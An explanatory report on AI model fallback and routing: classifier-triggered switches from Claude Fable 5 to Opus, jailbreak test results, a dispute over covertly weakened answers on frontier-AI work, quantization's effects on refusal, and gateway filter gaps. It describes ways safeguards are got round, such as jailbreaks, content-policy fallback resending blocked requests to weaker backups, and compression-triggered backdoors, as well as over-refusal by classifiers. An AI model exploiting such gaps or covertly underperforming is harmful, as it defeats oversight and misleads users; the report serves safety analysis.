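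| Extracting the model's reasoning | No recommended substitute for developers | Blocked | Blocked |

The help page for Fable 5 is less clear about the last row, because it lists distillation among the topics that may trigger a fallback. Otherwise the pattern is consistent. For example, a virology question that Fable 5 is not allowed to answer goes to Opus 5, whose biology classifiers are looser.

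Developers can let Anthropic choose the substitute model or list up to three, in order, from those permitted for the requested model. Anthropic doesn't publish the default substitutes for every model, so developers have to check the model name in each response to see which one served it.

A classifier can fire before the model starts writing or partway through the answer. If it fires before, the substitute answers the request. If it fires partway through a streamed answer, the user keeps the text already sent and the substitute continues from it, so a late block still lets through some of the stronger model's help. If the developer's program waits for the complete answer instead, Anthropic removes the partial text and the substitute starts again without seeing it. The same request may therefore get different answers depending on how the program receives the text.

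Anthropic's server keeps a conversation on the substitute for about an hour by storing the model's name with a code computed from the conversation so far, but not the messages themselves. This avoids paying for attempts that would probably fail again. The method isn't guaranteed to work, so a later message may still reach the original model. In Anthropic's apps, the menu stays on the Opus model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. If they do, the classifier may fire again because the flagged message is still there, so one false alarm can put a long conversation on the weaker model.

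If the substitute is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, the server skips it, returns the refusal and suggests a model the developer can call directly. A shortage of capacity on the weaker model therefore leads to more refusals. If the substitute also refuses, the server sends the request to the next model on the list. If they all refuse, the developer receives the last refusal. App users who are blocked twice can edit the message and try again. They can also turn switching off, in which case a block pauses the conversation.

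### Does the weaker model do less harm?

The argument for this kind of fallback is that a weaker model can do less harm with the same request. That holds only if the two models differ greatly in what they can do with it. The system card compares Mythos 5, run without safeguards, with Opus 4.8 on several cybersecurity tests.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produced a full working exploit for Firefox | 88.4% | 8.8% | 10 |
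| Steps completed towards exploiting Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% | 2 |
| Open-source targets where the model found a flaw that let it write to memory, or did better | 32.4% | 18.2% | 1.8 |
| Known vulnerabilities reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% | 1.07 |

The case for falling back to Opus 4.8 is therefore strong for requests to build exploits but weak for requests to reproduce known vulnerabilities. The Firefox test left out some of the browser's normal defences, so its percentages overstate what either model could do to a real user, but the difference between the models is still very large.

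An incident three days after the launch involved the kind of task where the difference is small. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. When the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in late June, and Fable 5 returned for general use on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

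Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no capability unique to its strongest model. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities, so switching models can't reduce harm much in these cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging.

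In a later, more detailed policy for Fable 5, Anthropic says it aims to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. It doesn't consider the discovery of those that other models can find highly concerning, so a request it blocks now could become acceptable as competitors release better models. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the newer model is allowed to look for vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them. This fits the test results, in which the stronger model had its largest advantage in exploit development.

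The argument also depends on the substitute's own guardrails. A model's risk depends on both how often it gives dangerous help and how useful that help is. Falling back to a weaker model makes the help less useful but may make it more frequent. Anthropic tested how often models give such help using an automated attacker built on a version of Opus 4.7 that it hadn't trained to refuse harmful requests. The attacker could exchange up to 400 turns with the target model and could go back or start over after a block. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, and Opus 4.8, with its default safeguards, to complete 57%.

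An attacker who could use both models would therefore have completed at least 57% of the tasks, however good Fable 5's classifiers were. Fallback doesn't create this risk, because the same person could select Opus 4.8 from the menu. Anthropic also chose tasks that older models could usually do, and described some of them as simple and possibly legitimate. But it drew them from a wider set that included developing ransomware and worms, and simple ransomware can do a lot of damage. For requests like that, whether Opus 4.8 refuses matters more than how capable it is, and Anthropic has to rely on that model's safety training and classifiers.

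Outside these special areas, the two models' guardrails were about equally good. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 failed on 3.1% of single harmful requests across 16 policy areas, and Opus 4.8 failed on 2.5%. The models may have differed in longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. With the Claude app's system prompt, Fable 5 responded appropriately throughout 96% of these conversations and Opus 4.8 throughout 85%, with margins of error of 6 and 7 points. Without that prompt, they scored 58% and 61%, so the app's instructions seem to have helped Fable 5 more. If the difference is real, a user who was switched to Opus 4.8 because of a security question and later mentioned self-harm in the same conversation would have got the model that handled it less well.

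Fallback also depends on whether the classifier fires and how early. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives attackers no advantage over Opus 4.8 because the classifiers fired consistently across its cyber tests, so it reported no separate cyber scores for Fable 5. In the test on Chrome's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. The stronger model handles the turns before the switch. Those turns may consist mostly of reading code, but without a separate score it is hard to tell how far the model gets.

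Someone who evades the classifier gets the full capability of Fable 5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a jailbreak within a few hours that produced answers to single questions about hacking. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but couldn't reliably get it to complete long tasks. These were interim results from a short test. Anthropic did better in a public competition, where about 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks, each for a single task. But the contestants attacked Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards, and couldn't automate their attacks through the developer interface.

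### Harmless requests that trigger a switch

At launch, Anthropic estimated that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions would not involve a fallback, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The remaining share, under 5%, includes correct flags as well as false ones, so it doesn't measure over-refusal. It is also an average over all users. If 2% of sessions were about biology and nearly all of them triggered a switch, the total could still be under 5% even though biologists could hardly use Fable 5.

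According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. A more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and Anthropic judged that false alarms were better than either a delay or the risk of helping someone make a biological weapon. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that shortly after the launch, asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a switch to another model, though the question got a normal answer soon afterwards.

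In early August 2026, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and asked experts for comments. It then produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork should now mostly stay on Fable 5, and doctors get more help with clinical tasks. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Anthropic doesn't consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research or drug development.

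The 85% figure doesn't measure how well the new classifier catches dangerous requests. Anthropic's classifiers have a safety margin, which means they flag some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Narrowing the margin reduces false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous requests. A classifier that is better at telling harmless and dangerous requests apart can reduce false alarms without missing more dangerous ones. Anthropic attributes the improvement to this better ability and reports that the new version still generally flags harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no rate of missed requests, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from greater accuracy.

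False alarms seem to remain more common in cybersecurity. Anthropic tells people to expect high fallback rates on Fable 5 and 5.1 even for routine security tasks. The newest safeguards on Fable 5.1 produce 60% fewer false alarms than before, but part of that drop is because Anthropic now permits searching for vulnerabilities, not because the classifier is more accurate.

A switch is milder than a refusal because the user still gets an answer. Opus probably answers a question about protein as well as Fable 5 would, but a scientist or programmer who chose Fable 5 for a long, difficult task loses more. Anyone measuring Fable 5's abilities also has to separate out the answers that Opus wrote, a problem that *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes.

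### The dispute over invisible limits

Anthropic at first didn't tell users when it was limiting the model for one category of requests. The original system card disclosed that Fable 5 would give deliberately weaker help with some work on frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that, according to the card, the intervention was "not visible to the user" and would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Unlike with a fallback, Fable 5 itself still wrote the answer, so a log of the served model would have been accurate but wouldn't have shown the change.

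Anthropic set the limit to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. It hid the limit because it expected the developers most likely to cause trouble to ignore its terms, which already forbade using Claude to develop competing models. Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model* also reported a national security reason, that foreign adversaries shouldn't get ahead of the United States in AI models and chips.

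Anthropic explained the secrecy in a statement that appears in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). If people see a notice each time a classifier fires, they can keep rewording a request until the notices stop. A visible classifier has to withstand this probing, and building one that does takes time. Anthropic reasoned that a hidden classifier could be narrower, with very few false positives, and ready sooner.

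The argument about probing is reasonable, but hiding the safeguard also makes its errors harder to find. When a visible classifier wrongly flags people, they can report it, and Anthropic asks them to. Someone who gets a quietly weakened answer is more likely to conclude that the model is bad at the task. The claim of very few false positives would then have rested on Anthropic's own measurements, with almost no chance for users to correct it.

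Trust was central to the critics' case. According to Understanding AI, Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him is "categorically misaligned". Others worried that academics could no longer benchmark the model reliably or use it for research in the public interest. The small share of affected traffic doesn't fully answer this objection, because AI researchers would have triggered the limit much more often than the average user and could not have known which of their disappointing answers were deliberate.

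Other objections would have applied even if the limit had been visible. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, and that this would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the policy strengthened the claim that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

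Anthropic ended the secrecy on 10 June, the day after the launch. It apologised, called the hidden design "the wrong tradeoff", and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology, and that developers would receive a reason for the refusal. The company warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. As of September 2026, Anthropic also discourages probing by charging for some refusals that arrive before any output. The charge applies to biology, distillation and frontier model development, the categories where it measures the fewest false positives.

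Willison welcomed the change but wrote that dropping the whole category would have been much better. Anthropic kept the category, and Opus 5.5 now has similar classifiers for frontier model development and visibly falls back to Opus 5 when they flag a request.

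## Falling back to smaller, local or compressed models

Products often switch models for reasons unrelated to risk. A user may have sent too many messages, the service may be overloaded or a phone may have lost its connection. Other users always get a smaller model because they have a cheaper plan or an older device. These substitute models also receive harmful requests, so their guardrails matter as much as the main model's.

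### Who gets the substitute

Usage limits affect a product's heaviest users. In October 2025, ChatGPT gave free users 10 messages with GPT-5 every five hours and Plus subscribers 160 every three hours, according to NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025). Once users reached the limit, GPT-5-mini answered instead. Heavy use isn't a sign of bad intent, but it includes long conversations about a personal crisis and repeated attempts to reword a refused request.

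OpenAI has often changed the substitute model. The table draws on OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an OpenAI help page on GPT-5.5, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s hidden backup model just got smarter*.

| When | Users who reached a limit on | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | GPT-4o (free plan) | GPT-4.1 mini |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | A mini version of GPT-5 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking (paid plans) | GPT-5.4 mini |
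| 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant Mini |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 (Plus and Go) | A mini version of GPT-5.5 |

Neither GPT-5.4 mini nor GPT-5.3 Instant Mini appeared in the model menu, so subscribers had to use up the limit before they could check how the substitute behaved. OpenAI's coding tool Codex instead offered users the choice of switching to a mini model when they reached 90% of the five-hour limit.

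In August 2026, OpenAI ended limits on text chats for the free and Go plans and made GPT-5.6 Luna their default (Engadget's *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send*). Luna is the smallest GPT-5.6 model, and Digital Trends' *ChatGPT enables unlimited chats on free accounts and upgrades to newer models* equates it with OpenAI's earlier "nano" size. A small model now answers all of these users' text messages instead of serving as a fallback. If they reach a limit on a tool such as image creation, they have to wait (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*). Since September, Plus and Pro subscribers also no longer drop to a mini model when they reach their voice limit, while Go subscribers get the mini voice model from the start (OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*).

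On the $200 plan, the switch from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 Thinking leads to an older model, not a mini one. Barlow (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* that OpenAI had corrected a billing mistake and that paying users could use up their allowance up to 40% faster. From December, Plus subscribers who use Codex will also have a single limit for coding and chat. Where reaching a limit triggers a switch to a substitute model, such changes increase the substitute's share of requests even if the models themselves stay the same.

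A cheaper plan affects users for longer than a usage limit does. When free and Go users lost automatic switching to the reasoning model in December 2025, they also lost the safeguard that sent sensitive conversations there, according to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025). The loss probably mattered less than it sounds, because OpenAI had already begun sending these conversations to GPT-5 Instant in October, saying that it now handled them as well as the reasoning model did.

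The plans differed again in late 2026, when paid users were getting GPT-6.2 while free and Go users stayed on Luna, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI запускає GPT-6.2*. In OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations with teenagers about emotional dependence, eating disorders and age-restricted goods and activities, GPT-6.2 followed the company's rules 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 77% to 80% for GPT-6. It also resists jailbreaks better but refuses slightly more legitimate requests, according to GeekWeek Interia's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. RBC-Ukraine gives no score for Luna on the conversations with teenagers, so the gap between the plans is unknown. The gap matters because many teenagers presumably use the free plan.

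An overload affects whoever is using the service at the time. In June 2026, OpenAI let the GPT-5.5 limit for free users vary with system conditions, so they could get fewer messages when the service was busy. Developers often have to arrange their own substitute model, since an overloaded provider may return an error, as Anthropic does. The substitute may come from another company with different safety training and rules.

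When a device loses its connection, an app with a local model can keep answering. ChatGPT's iPhone app doesn't switch to a local model and instead tells the user that it is waiting for a connection. Local models need a lot of memory, so an older phone may get a smaller or more heavily compressed copy. If the phone can't run one, it may send everything to a server, and its owner could then get stronger guardrails than someone with a new phone.

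### The NBC News tests

NBC News measured how much a switch of this kind could matter by trying one jailbreak on several OpenAI models, with questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, explosives and other harmful subjects.

| Model | How people could use it | Tests in which the jailbreak worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT's main model | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5-mini | ChatGPT, after a usage limit | 49% |
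| o4-mini | ChatGPT, as an older model | 93% |
| oss-20b and oss-120b | Free download | 243 of 250 (97.2%) |

If these results held in ChatGPT, a free user with no technical skill only had to send ten messages to be switched from a model that refused every time to one that complied about half the time.

The reporters also tried the jailbreak on the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok, asking about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. All of these models declined, so the jailbreak was not especially powerful in general, though it worked on some of OpenAI's models.

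This makes the comparison less conclusive than it looks from the percentages. NBC News used a single prompt and didn't publish it, because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the weakness in several of the models, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1238* describes the prompt as publicly documented, but NBC's article doesn't. A different jailbreak might have worked on GPT-5 and failed on the mini model. The number of tests on GPT-5-mini and o4-mini is also missing. At 90% confidence, 20 refusals are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 11%.

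It is also unclear which mini model the reporters tested. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 had two main models, each with its own mini version, and gpt-5-main-mini answered most free users after their tenth message. In the developer interface, the mini version was the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking-mini. NBC News didn't specify whether it used ChatGPT or the developer interface. If it used the developer interface, the 49% may describe gpt-5-thinking-mini rather than the model most free users got.

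The answers may not have been usable. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed ten of oss-120b's answers about biological weapons. Individual steps often appeared correct, but they seemed to come from different sources and were unlikely to work as a complete set of instructions. No similar review covers GPT-5-mini's answers.

OpenAI told NBC News that it constantly refines its models against such risks and may ban people who repeatedly ask harmful questions. OpenAI removed o4-mini and GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the results don't describe the current product. However, anyone who has downloaded the two oss models can keep using them.

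### Why a smaller model may be less safe

By contrast, OpenAI's own tests, reported in the GPT-5 card, found that gpt-5-thinking-mini did slightly better than the full model on two sets of biology prompts. On difficult prompts from testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, the mini model gave unsafe output 6.4% of the time and the full model 7.9%. On a selection of adversarial prompts from real use, the rates were 3.2% and 4.3%.

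Both sets of results can be right because OpenAI averaged over many prompts, whereas NBC News looked for one that worked and then used it repeatedly. A smaller model can do well on average and still have a weakness that a larger model in the same family lacks, and someone who knows that weakness can exploit it despite the good average.

Smaller models probably have more such weaknesses, partly because they are less able to recognise the purpose of a harmful request that looks innocent. Doing so takes some of the same ability that a model needs for other hard questions. But size alone doesn't explain the results for the open models. Judging by their names, oss-120b is about six times as large as oss-20b, yet together they refused only seven times in 250 tests.

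A company may also put less effort into a small model's safety. OpenAI trained every model in the GPT-5 family with "safe completions", a method that aims to make the answer safe instead of simply sorting requests into allowed and forbidden, but outside experts concentrated their testing on gpt-5-thinking.

Small, fast models also often answer without a reasoning step, which would make them less safe if OpenAI is right about the benefits of reasoning. Independent evidence is mixed. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) compared models with reasoning turned on and off and found no consistent effect on harmful output for most of them. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4, which gave less harmful output in most categories when it reasoned. Models often recognised in their reasoning that a request was controversial but still answered it in considerable detail. The NBC results also suggest that reasoning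 isn't enough, because o4-mini and both oss models are reasoning models.

Smaller models also know less, which can make a guardrail failure less dangerous. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly without web access, gpt-5-thinking-mini 22% and the even smaller nano version 11%. The mini model also gave fewer wrong answers than the full one (26% against 40%) because it left about half of the questions unanswered. A person who bypassed its guardrails would probably get fewer correct technical details.

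This advantage has limits. A small model with web search can look up facts it hasn't stored, and some harms, such as writing a threatening message or encouraging someone to stop eating, require hardly any knowledge. Small models have also become more capable. In 2026, OpenAI treated even GPT-5.6 Luna as highly capable in cybersecurity and biology, so the company doesn't rely on Luna being too weak to help.

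### Models on the user's own device

A local model keeps the guardrails built into its weights and any that the app installs alongside it. It loses those that run on the company's servers, unless the device contacts the server first.

OpenAI's biology safeguards suggest how much protection a server-side monitor can add. Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions to break AI models, collected 28,367 attempts to get information about biological weapons from gpt-5-thinking, which produced 277 high-quality jailbreak reports. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and found that its monitor would have blocked 58. The other two were not real violations. A local copy of the same model without the monitor would have shown the user all 58 answers.

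In a deliberately hard test, the monitor caught 84% of the dangerous biology answers, and 35% of its alarms were false. The UK AI Security Institute also found one jailbreak that got past every layer, but anyone using it would still have triggered numerous flags and, according to OpenAI, eventually a ban. A model that runs offline creates no company log, so nobody can notice the pattern or ban the account. The missing log is also a reason to want a local model, because private conversations stay on the device.

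Account signals are also harder to use offline. An app could give the local model a saved copy of ChatGPT's estimate of the user's age, but the copy would become outdated if the phone stayed offline.

Problems in local models are also harder to detect and fix. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a new version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. Because the model was hosted, OpenAI could replace it for everyone. The developer of a local model may receive no flags, and a repaired version reaches only the devices that install it. Two people with the same app can therefore be using models with different safety training until both have installed the update.

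An app can run a small safety classifier on the device to replace part of the server's protection. The classifier has to share memory and battery with the model, and it needs its own updates. It also protects only if the person controlling the device can't bypass it. Bypassing it may be difficult on a locked phone, but a user running an open model on a laptop can leave the filter out. Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that the user can also remove the safety training itself.

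### What compression does to the weights

The copy on a phone or laptop is usually not the exact model that its developer evaluated. To make it fit, someone has stored its weights at lower precision, a process known as quantization. A third party can often do this with a single command. Most models use 16 bits for each weight. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, and a common method spreads these evenly over the range of a small group of weights. If m is the lowest weight in the group and s the distance between two neighbouring values, the compressed version of a weight w is

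ŵ = m + s × round((w − m) / s).

Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45. Four bits give 16 values, which divide this range into 15 steps of 0.05, so a weight of 0.12 is rounded to 0.10, an error of −0.02. Eight bits give 256 values and make the steps 17 times smaller. Each group also has to store m and s, which adds half a bit per weight in groups of 64. At 4 bits, a model with 3 billion weights therefore shrinks from about 6 gigabytes to 1.7.

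Compression introduces billions of small errors into a model. Earlier research has found that refusal depends heavily on the first few words of a reply and on a single direction in the model's internal activity. Compression could therefore change refusal even when the model remains good at ordinary tasks. Findings from recent studies differ on how often this happens.

### Refusal before and after compression

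*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about 7 billion weights. The formats included seven levels of GGUF, a file format for running models locally, and two 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, which use sample text to decide how to round the weights. Each combination got the same harmful requests and tests of answer quality. A language model judged whether each reply was a refusal.

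In the table, a "hidden" loss means refusal fell by at least 10 percentage points while quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved. The numbers in the GGUF names are roughly the bits per weight. One of the two Q2_K cases narrowly missed the quality condition.

| Format | Models tested | Hidden losses | Largest change in refusal, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
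| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 2 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The Q4_K_M copies hardly changed, while some AWQ and GPTQ copies with about the same number of bits lost most of their refusals, so the number of bits is a poor guide to safety.

The study also compares two sizes of Llama 3.2. On its direct measure of refusal, which gives somewhat different figures from the judge's, the model with 1 billion weights lost 62 points under AWQ and 68 under GPTQ, while the one with 3 billion lost 23 and 21. The smaller model lost about three times as much, but this is only one pair of models. Kaya cites similar evidence from Park, Kim and Lee, who found that failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models.

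Some of these measurements should be treated with caution. The 1-billion-parameter model's quality score rose by more than 8 points after compression, which is doubtful because rounding the weights is unlikely to improve a model that much. For one copy of Mistral-7B, the judge and a simple search for refusal phrases gave refusal rates 65 points apart. As a check, Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 replies. It agreed with the first judge 89.9% of the time, and all ten cases stayed in the same category, but no humans labelled the replies.

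Kadadekar also tested an easy-to-compute warning sign. Models tend to open their refusals in a few standard ways, and copies that had lost refusals opened them in more varied ways. A score based on this variation flagged all ten problem cases for further testing and cleared 23 of the 45 compressed copies. But Kadadekar set the score's thresholds using the same 45 copies, so it would need new calibration elsewhere.

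### Two copies that changed in opposite directions

Kaya studied three models with 3 to 4 billion weights and decided on the main tests before collecting data. In one test, the model received a harmful request and the start of a compliant answer, and Kaya measured how often it continued the answer. In the other, it received jailbreak prompts and had to begin the answer itself. A language model judged whether the content did what the prompt asked.

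Given 562 requests with the start of an answer already filled in, Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content 18.0% of the time at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits, while Llama-3.2-3B's rate didn't change. On 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama complied 45.0% of the time at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits, and Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear change. The third model, Qwen3-4B, had no significant change in either test.

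The compressed Llama's refusal rate also rose by 5.7 percentage points on harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so part of the change was over-refusal rather than improved safety.

Compression to 8 bits did not significantly change any overall rate, but the judge's label still changed for 3% to 10% of the prompts that included the start of an answer. These changes went in both directions and roughly cancelled out, so here too a single changed answer is weak evidence of a change in the overall rate.

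Kaya's results conflict with Kadadekar's for Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ made the model refuse much less, but in Kaya's jailbreak test, AWQ barely changed how often it complied and GPTQ made it comply 5.2 points less often. The prompts differed, since Kadadekar's headline results come from plain harmful requests. The compressed copies also differed, because AWQ and GPTQ can round the same weights differently depending on the software and sample text. The studies agree on Q4_K_M, which caused no significant change in the two models Kaya tested with it.

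Kaya then tried to find out whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. Let W be the original weights and E the rounding error that 4-bit compression adds. Kaya built models with weights

W + aE

for several values of a. The ordinary compressed model has a = 1. With a = −1, every error has the opposite sign, and the estimated change in behaviour also pointed the other way in both models. Doubling the error made the change larger. Random errors of the same size, by contrast, moved the models in both directions and averaged close to zero. The particular pattern of rounding errors mattered more than their size.

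This makes a quick quality check unreliable. At half the real error, Llama's predictions on ordinary text were almost unchanged, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points. A different pattern of error could presumably reduce refusals instead, with just as little effect on those predictions.

The study gives stronger evidence for the direction of the change than for its size. It covers three small models with answers capped at 128 tokens (word pieces), and many answers reached the cap. For Qwen2.5-3B, the increase was 19.4 points by human labels (range 6.0 to 33.4) but 6.2 by the judge's. All the human labels came from one person, Kaya.

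*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) points to a similar mix of small and large effects. At full precision, the five models tested refused between 10.2% and 74.9% of harmful medical requests, a wider gap than compression caused in any of them. Still, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 37.3% to 30.7% at 4 bits, although its medical knowledge scores held up better than those of the other models.

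Compression can also affect models that run on a server. A model keeps intermediate results from a conversation in a working memory called the KV cache, and an operator can compress that memory without changing the model's weights or name. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured refusal on 320 harmful requests. At 8 and 4 bits, the overall refusal rates mostly stayed within a few points of the original. At 2 bits, they fell from 72.8% to 13.4% for Gemma-2-9B and from 65.3% to 34.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Even at 4 bits, individual responses changed in both directions while the totals stayed steady. Mistral-7B's refusals fell only from about 114 to 107, but it answered 23 requests that it had previously refused and refused about 16 that it had answered.

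Kaya recommends compressing to 8 bits where memory allows, and otherwise testing each compressed copy against its original. Testing only the original can also miss deliberate tampering. Kaya cites Egashira and colleagues, who showed that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after someone compresses it.

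## Safety checks that apply on one path and not on another

The same model can give different results on two paths because the safety checks around it differ. This can easily happen in products that rent models from several providers. Such products often use a gateway, which is software that handles routing, retries, filters and caching between an application and the providers. The providers run their own classifiers, and the gateway's operator can add filters and choose which requests they cover.

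### Where a filter belongs

An operator can attach a filter to a single model, an endpoint, an API key (the code a program sends to identify itself) or the whole gateway. This choice determines whether the filter still applies when another model takes over.

| Filter attached to | Does it cover a backup model? | How a request can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Only if the operator attaches it to the backup too | The gateway switches models |
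| An endpoint | Yes, if the backup is behind the same endpoint | The program calls the same model through another endpoint |
| An API key | Yes | The program uses another key |
| The whole gateway | Yes | The program calls the provider directly, or its key or team has an exemption |

LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, introduced filters that can be applied to individual models in *v1.74.9-stable*. They are useful when a company runs one model on its own servers and rents another, and needs to remove personal data only from requests to the rented one. The example in the release notes attaches a text-moderation filter to a Claude model and runs it after the model answers.

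LiteLLM also has global filters, but *v1.83.10* let teams opt out of specific ones in their own settings. A key can also have a setting that turns global filters off, and version 1.88.0 changed the gateway to save that setting with the key. An administrator therefore has to check the team and key settings to know whether a global filter applies to a request.

Two paths can both have a jailbreak filter and still check very different amounts of text. Databricks, a data and AI company, attaches filters to endpoints, according to its *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*. Each filter uses a second language model to check whether a request or answer breaks a rule. That model receives only the user's latest message or the assistant's answer, without the earlier conversation, the system prompt, tool data or images. Databricks acknowledges that the filter can't detect an attack that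 builds up gradually over several messages. Anthropic's classifiers, by contrast, check all of the model's input, including files and search results.

### One request and its backup

Suppose a company's assistant normally uses a rented model, A, and falls back to model B, which runs on the company's own servers. The operator has put an output filter for threats and harassment on A but not on B. An employee asks the assistant to write a threatening letter to a former colleague.

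1. The gateway checks that the employee's key is valid, may use A and has money left in its budget.
2. It sends the request to A, but A's provider is overloaded and returns an error.
3. After a set number of retries, the gateway sends the request to B.
4. B writes the letter, and the gateway returns it.

If A had been available and had written the letter, the filter would have blocked it. With B, the only guardrail is B's own safety training.

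This happens if the gateway applies the filters attached to the served model. If it applies those attached to the requested model instead, A's filter also checks B's answer and catches the letter. But suppose the company's own model comes first, the rented one is the backup, and a filter that removes personal data is attached only to the rented model. Under the second rule, that filter would never run, and a fallback would send the data to the outside provider. An operator who attaches filters to models therefore needs to know which rule the gateway follows.

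LiteLLM has addressed the same problem for access rights and budgets. According to its *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*, the gateway checks whether the caller may use each backup model before trying it. Earlier releases could return an answer from a model the caller had no right to use. The gateway also rechecks the budget, because a request to a free model is exempt from budget checks and could otherwise fall back to an expensive one. If either lookup fails, the gateway skips the backup. The fallback documentation doesn't describe a similar check for filters.

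### Resending a blocked request

LiteLLM has three types of fallback. One handles requests that are too long for the first model, the content-policy fallback handles requests that the provider has blocked under its rules, and a general type covers other errors, such as rate limits. The operator lists the backup models in order, and they can come from different providers. One of LiteLLM's examples resends requests blocked by Microsoft's Azure service to a Claude model.

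The content-policy fallback is useful when a provider blocks a harmless request. A pharmacist's question about lethal doses or a novelist's murder scene may trigger one company's filter and not another's. If two providers each block 5% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, both will block only 0.25% of them.

The same mechanism can also let a second model answer a harmful request that the first one blocked. In the invented product from earlier, the main path failed on 1% of risky requests and the backup on 40%, for an overall rate of 2.95%. Suppose the gateway instead resends every request that the main model blocks to the backup. The main model still answers 1% of risky requests, and the backup answers 40% of the other 99%, so the overall failure rate is 1% + 0.99 × 40% = 40.6%. Overloads send the backup a roughly ordinary mix of requests, whereas a content-policy fallback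 sends it the ones that another provider has just judged dangerous.

This example assumes that every refusal triggers the fallback, which is unlikely. LiteLLM's content-policy fallback responds to an error from the provider, but a refusal written by the model comes back as an ordinary answer and doesn't trigger it. If half of the main model's refusals were ordinary answers, the overall failure rate would be about 20.8%. The result therefore depends on whether the provider's classifier or the model stops the request, which the user usually can't see.

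Anthropic's classifier refusals are harder for a gateway to recognise. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that they arrive as successful responses with a special stop reason, and that a refused request in a batch job counts as "succeeded". A gateway that checks only for errors will treat the refusal as a finished answer. LiteLLM's *v1.83.3-stable*, released in April 2026, added a mapping for this stop reason.

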